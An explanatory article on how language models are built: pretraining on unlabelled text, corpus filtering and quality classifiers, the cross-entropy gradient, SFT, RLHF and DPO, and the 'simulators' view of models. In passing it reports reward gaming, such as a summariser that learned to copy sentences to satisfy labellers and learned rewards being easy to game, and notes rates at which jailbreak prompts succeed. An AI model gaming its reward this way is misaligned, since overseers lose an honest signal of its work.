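# Pretraining on unlabelled text, then fine-tuning on human feedback: how a language model learns without verdicts and is steered afterwards

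## The two stages, and what counts as a label

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model that starts from random settings learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The pretraining text isn't marked as good or bad. Those judgements come in post-training, from people who write example answers or pick the better of two, and now also from programs that check answers and from other AI models.

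People in the field call the pretraining text "unlabelled", which is true in one sense and false in another. The difference is easiest to see from how training works.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have 250,624.

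For any run of tokens, the model outputs one probability for each entry in the vocabulary, and these add up to one. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the upright bar means "given". A large set of numbers, the *parameters*, determines the probabilities, and training means adjusting these numbers. That version of GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, and the biggest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion.

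The training program uses a measure of error, the *loss*, to determine how to change the model's parameters. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a tiny probability gives a large loss. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Bats are not blind." After "Bats are", the model gives "not" a probability of 0.05. After "Bats are not", it gives "blind" 0.40, and after "Bats are not blind", it gives the full stop 0.50. The losses are 3.00, 0.92 and 0.69, or 1.54 on average. One training step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average, so that next time the model gives "not" a probability slightly above 0.05. Pretraining repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

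### Targets and verdicts

In much of machine learning, a label is the right answer that somebody attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Raw text is already full of such answers. In the sentence "Bats are not blind", the right answer for what follows "Bats are not" is "blind". The token that actually comes next is called the *target*. Each token in a document is the target for the tokens before it, so a trillion tokens of text yield about a trillion targets without anyone annotating them.

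Unlike a target, a *verdict* is an explicit judgement, by a person or a program, that a text or an answer is good, bad, or better than another. "Unlabelled" means only that the raw text comes without verdicts. Suppose another page in the mixture reads "Bats are blind." "Blind" is now the target after "Bats are", and the training step raises its probability just as it would if the sentence were true, because a target is simply what somebody wrote. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, notes that the usual training objective does not separate important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as one synonym in place of another.

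The text does contain plenty of judgements in the everyday sense. Under the page about blind bats, a reader may have commented that this is a myth. A model that trains on the whole thread learns that such comments tend to follow such claims, which is a real piece of information about what people think is false. But the training program handles the comment as more targets. It does not go back and lower the probability of the claim. (Somebody also decided which pages to include in the first place, and that is a judgement on whole documents.)

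### The same sentence in each stage

Next-token training produces a *base model*, which continues text. An answer to a question is only one possible continuation. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained version names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. A base model given the question "Are bats blind?" may well answer it, or may produce more quiz questions, because the web has pages of both kinds.

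*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, is the usual remedy. A person writes or selects an answer to a prompt, and the pair is a *demonstration*, such as the prompt "Are bats blind?" with the answer "Bats are not blind." The model then trains on the answer with the same loss and the same five or so target tokens as before. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, while the prompt's tokens serve as context. But this time somebody thought the answer worth imitating, so the demonstration carries an implicit verdict. That verdict is always favourable, because plain SFT has no way to show the model an answer and mark it as bad.

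For a *comparison*, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A careful labeller picks our sentence "Bats are not blind" over "Yes, bats are blind and find their way by sound alone", but may prefer an answer that says bats can see and that many also navigate by echo. The verdict is now explicit, but it only ranks one answer against the other, without giving the labeller's reason or how much better they thought the chosen answer was.

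Developers can use comparisons in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score as a whole. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The language model has no target text to copy at this stage. Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

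### How the method came about

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings for about a decade when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work on much harder tasks. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a formula for success. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A reward model fitted to these choices scored the programs' other behaviour, so people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

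Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019. They started from a pretrained GPT-2 and had labellers pick the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote in a requested style, and people preferred it to the original 86 per cent of the time. For summaries they used 60,000 choices, but the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. In the next summarisation project, researchers closely supervised about 80 contractors. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web account of the project, reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion trained only on written summaries.

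Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then went beyond a single task in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3 and a broad range of customers' requests, and hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rank answers to another 33,000. They used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The labellers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's. The model was called InstructGPT, and its three steps of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard recipe.

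### What a pipeline looks like in 2026

The standard recipe has since changed, and Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, think it changed more in the past year than in the previous three. By their account, open developers had settled in 2024 on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central to the recipe. In 2026 developers began to train several specialist models and merge them into one.

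Next-token training now also has a separate last part, *mid-training*, which continues the same prediction task on a smaller amount of selected text, with more mathematics, code and long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical, and the K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion. Mid-training overlaps with post-training; K2-Horizon's mid-training text, for example, includes instruction following and records of AI agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) computes the mid-training loss only on the agent's own turns, as in SFT. When the loss also covered the output of the agent's tools, the final model's score on a software benchmark fell by about 10 points. A 2026 base model may therefore have trained on many demonstrations before the stage called post-training.

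Verdicts come less and less from people. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* and skip the reward model. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), they often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. When no simple check exists, another AI model often judges the output, and Lambert notes that much of the "human" feedback in RLHF is now AI feedback.

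People still decide what the checkers reward. One of the K2 Team's scoring rules for factual questions gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for an admission of not knowing. If a question has an answer, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the guess is more than 25% likely to be right. Choosing a higher figure than 0.25 would reward a more cautious model.

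The order of the stages varies too. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe eight post-training stages at Amazon, starting with SFT, continuing through reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and ending with RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and the model then spends less time training against it. The K2 Team nearly reversed this order for its largest model. It trained five specialists with reinforcement learning, merged them, and then used SFT to close the gaps found in testing.

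| | InstructGPT (2022) | K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | Rufus-Air (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | started from GPT-3 | 15.1 trillion tokens, then about 1.9 trillion of mid-training | started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base |
| SFT | about 13,000 prompts | about 330 billion tokens | 9.01 million examples, 27.0 billion tokens in the loss |
| New human comparisons | rankings for 33,000 prompts | no such stage | none |
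| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts | 5,600, 7,500 and 15,000 tasks for three of the five specialists | 121,161 reasoning prompts and 75,815 RLHF prompts, among others |

In the K2-Horizon column, pretraining and mid-training make up about 98 per cent of the tokens and SFT about 2 per cent, or 330 billion tokens. InstructGPT's demonstrations in 2022 came to only about 4 million tokens, assuming 300 tokens each. The K2 Team generated its SFT data mostly with two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text are also synthetic. Comparisons are scarcer than demonstrations even in collections built for general use. The Allen Institute for AI's public sets, which supplied the data for the main experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), hold 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 comparison pairs, or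 about eight demonstrations for every pair.

Token counts are a poor guide to the resources each stage uses, though. Pretraining took most of the K2 Team's computing, but for Chang and colleagues, who began with another company's base model, SFT was the largest expense they could account for. The biggest American laboratories seem to have shifted their computing towards reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in which pretraining falls from 67 per cent of their computing in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 to 55 per cent. These figures come from outside the laboratories, and the later quarters are estimates, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

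The direction is still plausible, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training material. K2-Horizon's specialist for office work trained on batches of 64 tasks, with 32 attempts at each. Early in training, an attempt averaged about 27,000 tokens, including some output from the model's tools. The 64 task descriptions in a batch therefore led to 2,048 attempts and roughly 55 million tokens.

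## Assembling the text: what goes in and which judgements slip in

Before training a model, a developer throws away most of the text it has collected. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists how much text remained after each step for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The company began with 245 billion web pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

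### From web pages to clean text

A web page mixes its text with menus, adverts and layout code, so a program called a parser extracts the text. Common parsers often mangle formulas or lose the indentation that gives Python code its meaning, so Reflection AI used its own. A lot of scientific writing exists only as PDFs, so an image-reading model transcribes each page. On a blank or blurred page, the model sometimes gets stuck repeating a line or counting upwards, so another program looks for such loops and drops those pages.

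To remove duplicates, the company then computed a short fingerprint of each page's text and kept one page per fingerprint, which left 97 billion pages. But two copies of a news story that differ only in the date have different fingerprints. To catch these, software finds pages that share many short runs of tokens, then counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or swap to turn one page into the other. If the number is small enough, the software removes the lower-ranked page. This second pass cut the English text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. The company also removed documents that overlapped heavily with test questions, because a good score means little if the model has trained on the test.

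A small classifier predicts the language of each page. Reflection AI did this before the near-duplicate pass, as part of a wider sorting into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages. Simple rules then drop pages that, for example, are very short or have unusually long words on average. The sorting matters at this step because a page of proofs doesn't look much like a page of prose. Reflection AI tried one widely used set of rules, from an older corpus called MassiveWeb, on the technical web text it had ended up keeping, and the rules would have deleted 80 to 88 per cent of it.

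So the company wrote separate rules for each kind of page, which brought the total down to 19.5 trillion tokens. Quality classifiers then halved that to 9.7 trillion. About 9 per cent of the 111 trillion tokens remained, including 35 per cent of the mathematics but less than 7 per cent of the general English.

### What counts as quality

A quality classifier is a small program that gives every page a score. At Reflection AI, someone wrote instructions for judging pages, and a large language model followed them to label several hundred thousand pages as good or bad. The company then trained a small classifier to predict those labels, because the large model would be too expensive to run on every page.

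Classifiers built from different instructions rank pages differently. Reflection AI hand-picked a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages and tested how often a classifier scored a good page above a bad one. Its own classifier did so 91 per cent of the time. Two popular public classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, did so 65 and 52 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The company chose the pages, and chose tricky ones, which gave its own classifier an advantage. Still, the three classifiers would have produced quite different corpora. The company also compared training results and found that a model needed about 1.35 times as much computing with DCLM's ranking as with its own to reach the same loss on general web text.

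SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how text for a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters was scored from 0 to 4 for "educational value". The company set a separate threshold for each of 26 topics, with lower ones in fields full of rare knowledge. A single threshold would presumably have kept plenty of science but very few pages about hobbies. Even so, writing that sounds like a lesson scores higher under such a system, so a tidy article claiming that bats are blind could easily outscore a badly spelt forum post that corrects the claim.

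These scores are verdicts, but the language model isn't trained on them. They affect its training only through how often each document appears. A page that appears three times counts three times in the loss, and a page that a filter removed doesn't count at all. As with plain SFT, the training data contains no text marked as bad.

### Personal data, sexual words and toxicity

Developers can mask personal data and keep the rest of the page. SK Telecom replaced e-mail addresses and phone numbers with a placeholder for each type, so that the surrounding sentence still made sense. It did this only for text it had collected itself, and relied on the publishers of public datasets to have handled the personal data in theirs.

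Developers usually delete sexual and toxic text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four well-known filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary. Word lists ignore context, so they remove sex education along with pornography. The other two are classifiers that score text for toxicity, and someone has to choose the score at which text counts as toxic. The study used each classifier's default threshold.

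They then took the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and compared how often each filter flagged sentences about different groups. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5 per cent for cisgender people. The slur list flagged slightly fewer sentences about transgender people (3.5 per cent) than about cisgender people (5.7 per cent). For Central Americans, the sexual list flagged 99.3 per cent, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent of the same sentences. Because these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, they don't measure how much of all writing about a group is removed. They do show that which groups' pages are removed depends heavily on the filter a developer picks.

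Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so a random sample might well give a lower figure. All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that another safety classifier found to be toxic or demeaning.

### One mixture worked through

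Once the text is clean, somebody decides how much of each kind the model gets. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source they used for Soofi S, a publicly funded German model with about 32 billion parameters. Their main tool is the number of times training passes through a source:

effective tokens = raw tokens × number of passes

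After removing accidental duplicates, developers repeat some of the text deliberately. One collection of German web pages, the top tenth by educational score, holds 60.9 billion tokens. They include it 8.4 times, which yields 512 billion tokens and raises its share of the text from 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. They mostly include high-quality English web text two or three times. They leave out "Medium-Quality" English web text, which removes about 4.3 trillion of the 16.35 trillion raw tokens. With repeats, the remaining 12 trillion become a pool of 23 trillion.

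| Category | First phase, billion tokens | Share | Second phase, billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 11,601 | 50.3% | 2,293 | 36.4% |
| Code | 3,375 | 14.6% | 1,033 | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 2,366 | 10.3% | 744 | 11.8% |
| Academic and encyclopedic | 1,841 | 8.0% | 402 | 6.4% |
| German | 1,655 | 7.2% | 965 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 1,408 | 6.1% | 330 | 5.2% |
| Instruction (SFT) | 805 | 3.5% | 536 | 8.5% |
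| Total | 23,051 | 100% | 6,303 | 100% |

These are the pools the team prepared, with approximate counts. The model trained on about 20 trillion tokens from the first and 6.6 trillion from the second, then on 0.1 trillion tokens that included very long documents.

To choose the German part of the mixture, the team tested twelve candidates on a much smaller model, using 100 billion tokens for each. It chose the one with the best average rank on four measures: prediction error and benchmark accuracy, each in English and in German. None of these measures concerned how the model would treat people.

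The second phase serves as mid-training. The training program gradually shrinks its steps, and the team saves its best material for this phase because it believes the model retains it best then. Reflection AI's mid-training data differed more from ordinary web text. In the main part, which had 850 billion tokens, 90 per cent of the data was new and 45 per cent was about coding skills. Other language models had turned much of the source material into worked problems and tutorials. Where possible, programs ran the code or checked the answers, and AI judges assessed the explanations. Examples that failed were repaired or discarded, so preparing this text involved many judgements, even though it officially counts as unlabelled.

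### Instructions before post-training

The table understates how much of Soofi S's text already resembles an assistant's responses, because Droste and colleagues file mathematical demonstrations under "Reasoning". Counting those, the first phase has 1.57 trillion tokens from collections made for SFT, or 6.8 per cent of the pool. The second phase has 927 billion, or 14.7 per cent, including a safety set of 60 million tokens and a set of about a billion whose name suggests reward-model training. The team reports that early exposure to this format makes the later move to SFT less abrupt and strengthens the base model's step-by-step reasoning.

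SK Telecom also lists "Instruction" as a separate category in A.X K2's pretraining data. Its share rises from 3.45 per cent in the first stage to 22.49 per cent in the second, while web text falls from 70 to 26 per cent. The stages used 6.4 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens, so they included roughly 220 and 315 billion tokens of instruction text. The official SFT dataset used afterwards holds 61 billion tokens, so pretraining included almost nine times as much instruction-style text. A polite answer from a 2026 base model is therefore weak evidence that it learned the habit from the open web.

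### Whether to remove toxic text

A model learns to write like the text it is trained on, which is an obvious reason to remove toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping some of it, because a model that represents toxicity well is easier to steer away from it.

Their reasoning starts with how a model stores concepts. As it reads, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in them. The model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measure how entangled a concept is by its nearest neighbour:

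E(i) = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is separate from all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies on the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature with few training examples was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples, its entanglement fell towards the level of the other features, about 0.8. So if a corpus contains hardly any abuse, toxicity may share its direction with something harmless, and pushing the model away from toxicity would damage the harmless concept.

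The researchers took about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, for a total of up to 25.7 billion tokens. At each step they trained two models with 1 billion parameters each.

They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt that asked for respectful language. In *steering*, they found the directions that separate toxic from harmless text in 30 of the model's components, and shifted the activations along those directions as the model generated text. They also tried ordinary SFT and DPO. An automatic tool, Perspective, scored the models' continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

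| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
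| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model with 4chan in its training text was clearly worse than the clean model without treatment, but better after every treatment. With strong steering, prompts built to force harmful answers also worked on it less often, 38.5 per cent of the time compared with 46 per cent for the clean model.

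With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 per cent. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the best share was 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the test.

The most dramatic numbers in the table come from strong steering, but they are not the most convincing, because strong steering also does a lot of damage. A rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right next token falls by nearly half. A fairer comparison is between models at a similar loss, such as medium steering with 4chan (2.85) and strong steering without it (2.88). The 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is better evidence, because toxicity on RTP drops from 29.7 to 13.0 with almost no increase in loss, and developers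 use DPO in practice. With SFT the improvement is only about two points.

It is also unclear how far these results carry over to large models. Soofi S was trained on roughly 1,200 times as much text. Making abuse ten per cent of its first phase would take 2 trillion tokens, more than all the German in it. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share by experiment. C4 is also unusually clean, because its makers filtered it with the same list of sexual words that Stranisci and colleagues tested. A corpus with lighter filtering may already contain enough abuse for a model to learn the concept, and adding more would then only do harm.

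### Which aims favour which choice

Good evidence supports filtering as well. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that cleaning the corpus before training made models much less toxic and their writing slightly worse, with almost no effect on other tasks. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a small corpus in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus can't explain the fall in bias.

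Neither finding contradicts Li and colleagues, whose untreated model also got worse with 4chan. The disagreement is mostly about which model matters, the pretrained one or the one people eventually use. A company that runs a post-trained assistant on its own computers has some reason to keep toxic text, especially if the assistant has to recognise abuse, because ToxiGen scores for spotting toxic text rose steadily with the share of 4chan. A team that publishes a base model has more reason to filter, since many users will run it untreated. There is also more reason to filter if strangers can retrain the model. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training only bypassed the mechanisms that produce toxic text, and further training easily brought the toxic output back.

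Adding text may shape a model's conduct more than filtering does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. But it also cites work in which strict filtering left models deeply ignorant of chosen technical topics, which is the aim when the knowledge is dangerous.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training text, using medicine as the example. When the researchers filtered out individual medical tokens, the models learned to refuse medical questions as well as an unfiltered model did, or better. When they removed whole documents, refusal carried over poorly to new cases. They think a missing subject is easier to handle than toxicity because the model only has to tell familiar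 text from unfamiliar text, whereas toxic remarks combine ordinary words in a nasty way. So the argument for keeping some abuse in the corpus doesn't extend to instructions for making a nerve agent, because a model can learn to refuse requests for them without having read them.

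## Training on next-token prediction: why the objective has no place for right and wrong

People make many judgements while they assemble the training text, but once training starts, a short formula determines every change to the model. The formula has no term for good or bad. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the trained model has a notion of right and wrong.

### The loss and its gradient

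At each position, the model first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here zⱼ is the score of token j, pⱼ is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example in which scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

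The full name of the loss in the example about bats is *cross-entropy loss*. In terms of the scores, it is:

loss = −ln p_target = ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)] − z_target

To lower the loss, the training program needs to know how fast it changes as each score changes. These rates are the *gradient*. When zⱼ rises slightly, the logarithm of the sum rises at the rate pⱼ. The last term contributes −1 if j is the target and nothing otherwise. So:

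gradient for score j = pⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the same result for a language model and carries it back one layer, to the activations that produce the scores. Similar steps reach the rest of the parameters, and the program then adjusts them all so that the scores move against their gradients.

Suppose a document begins "Newcomers should be" and each word is one token. The model gives "welcomed" a probability of 0.70 as the next token, "expelled" 0.20, and all other tokens 0.10 in total.

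| | "welcomed" | "expelled" | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient if the document continues "welcomed" | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Gradient if the document continues "expelled" | +0.70 | −0.80 | +0.10 |

If the document continues "expelled", the step raises the score of "expelled" and lowers that of "welcomed". The change is larger than it would be if the document continued "welcomed", only because the model gave "expelled" a lower probability. The meaning of the words doesn't affect the change, because y records which token came next and p is the model's prediction.

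*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) expresses the same gradient in the form of reinforcement learning. The model draws a token from its own distribution and gets a reward only if the token matches the document. The reward is 1 divided by the token's probability, so it would be 5 for a match on "expelled" and about 1.4 for a match on "welcomed". Every other token gets zero reward and loses probability only because probabilities must sum to one. The reward does not depend on whether a word is kind or cruel.

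### What a kind preference costs

Now suppose the mixture contains 100 documents with this opening, of which 60 continue "welcomed" and 40 continue "expelled". A model that predicts exactly those proportions has an average loss of:

−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The unit is the *nat*, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. A model that leans towards the kind answer, with 0.9 for "welcomed" and 0.1 for "expelled", does worse:

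−0.6 × ln 0.9 − 0.4 × ln 0.1 = 0.984

Its loss falls from 0.511 to 0.105 on each of the 60 friendly documents but rises from 0.916 to 2.303 on each of the 40 hostile ones, so its total loss is higher.

Training therefore removes the preference. Averaged over the 100 documents, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 for "welcomed" and 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for "expelled". If the program subtracted this gradient from the scores, one step would lower the probability of "welcomed" from 0.90 to 0.83. Further steps would bring it towards 0.60, where the average gradient is zero.

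The objective doesn't favour cruelty either, since a model that leaned just as hard towards "expelled" would have an even higher loss, 1.424, because fewer documents continue that way. By Gibbs' inequality, only the true proportions give the lowest average loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) puts this in terms of KL divergence, the measure behind the KL penalty in RLHF. Minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the data and the model's predictions. For the kind-leaning model, that divergence is 0.311, the difference between its loss and the lowest possible loss.

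A different measure of error wouldn't help. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between prediction and outcome, both have this property. On the same 100 documents, the Brier score is 0.48 for the 0.6/0.4 prediction and 0.66 for 0.9/0.1, where lower is better. The logarithmic loss is also *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 1979 proof that every rule that is both proper and local is equivalent to the logarithmic loss.

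Real models don't reach the minimum, but they come surprisingly close in calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters factual and mathematical questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched how often they were right, so answers with 70 per cent confidence were correct about 70 per cent of the time.

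They explain this by arguing that training should leave no easy way to reduce the loss. If a model were 70 per cent confident on questions where it was right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence there would reduce the loss, so training should already have lowered it. They prove part of this argument and assume the rest. Correcting the lean towards kindness in the example would be a similarly easy way to reduce the loss, though the researchers did not test moral questions.

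### How context picks out a writer

A model usually has more than three words of context. The earlier text in a document contains information about who wrote it, and a model that uses this information predicts the next token more accurately.

Suppose 40 per cent of the writers in the mixture are hostile to newcomers. Half of the hostile writers use a slur early in the document, and 1 per cent of the others do. After one slur, the probability that the writer is hostile follows from Bayes' rule:

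P(hostile | slur) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.200 / 0.206 = 0.97

Suppose that hostile writers continue "Newcomers should be" with "expelled" 85 per cent of the time, and other writers do so 10 per cent of the time. Across all writers, the probability of "expelled" is then 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40, as before. Suppose also that within each group, using a slur makes no difference to the continuation.

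| What the model has seen | Probability of a hostile writer | Best prediction for "expelled" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| An early passage without a slur | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| An early passage with a slur | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The training program never performs this calculation, and no document comes with a note about its writer. The loss is lowest when the predictions match the proportions in each context, which are the proportions Bayes' rule gives. One word has roughly doubled the probability of "expelled" without changing the model's parameters.

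In training, each token is a target once and then context for the tokens that follow. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated these roles by replacing about a tenth of the tokens in a model's training text. The wrong tokens served only as targets in some runs and only as context in others. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words that another language model had picked. Random replacements harmed the model's later predictions on clean text more than plausible ones did when used as targets, but less when used as context.

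This matters for anyone who hopes to keep bad text out of a model by leaving it out of the loss. Yuan and colleagues left the plausible wrong words out of the loss, and this didn't reduce the damage even though they knew where every one was. Marking the same words as unreliable in the input undid about 40 per cent of the damage. These words were errors rather than insults, but a slur left out of the loss can likewise still teach the model what tends to follow slurs.

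### Models as simulators of writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed in a small experiment that a network can learn to tell writers apart without labels. He invented an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes one set of statements, A, another believes a different set, B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, none labelled by author.

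When the network wrote its own articles, 31 per cent were consistent with the A authors, 33 per cent were consistent with the B authors, and the rest mixed the two sets. Andreas then used a *probe*, a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. From the activations at the fifth token, the probe identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for A articles, 89 per cent of its statements came from set A. So the network represented the author's type, and changing that representation changed what it wrote.

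It would make little sense to ask whether this network believes A or B. Andreas argues that the same is true of a language model trained on writers who disagree, and that beliefs belong to the writers it models in a given context. If that is right, it is a poor question to ask whether a base model is for or against newcomers without specifying a context.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, bases a general view of language models on this distinction. janus calls the model the *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*, and compares the model to the laws of physics. If a student fails an exam, the failure is the student's, even though the laws of physics govern everything the student does. Similarly, a hostile character in a model's output shows that the model can produce such a character, not that the model itself is hostile.

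janus also proposes a *prediction orthogonality thesis*, according to which a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals at all. The reasoning is that the loss scores how well a prediction matches the text, whatever the people in the text want. During pretraining, the model's own output is never fed back to it or judged by its consequences, so the training gives it no incentive to bring about one outcome in the world over another. But the thesis assumes that the model has really learned to predict and nothing else, which a low loss doesn't guarantee.

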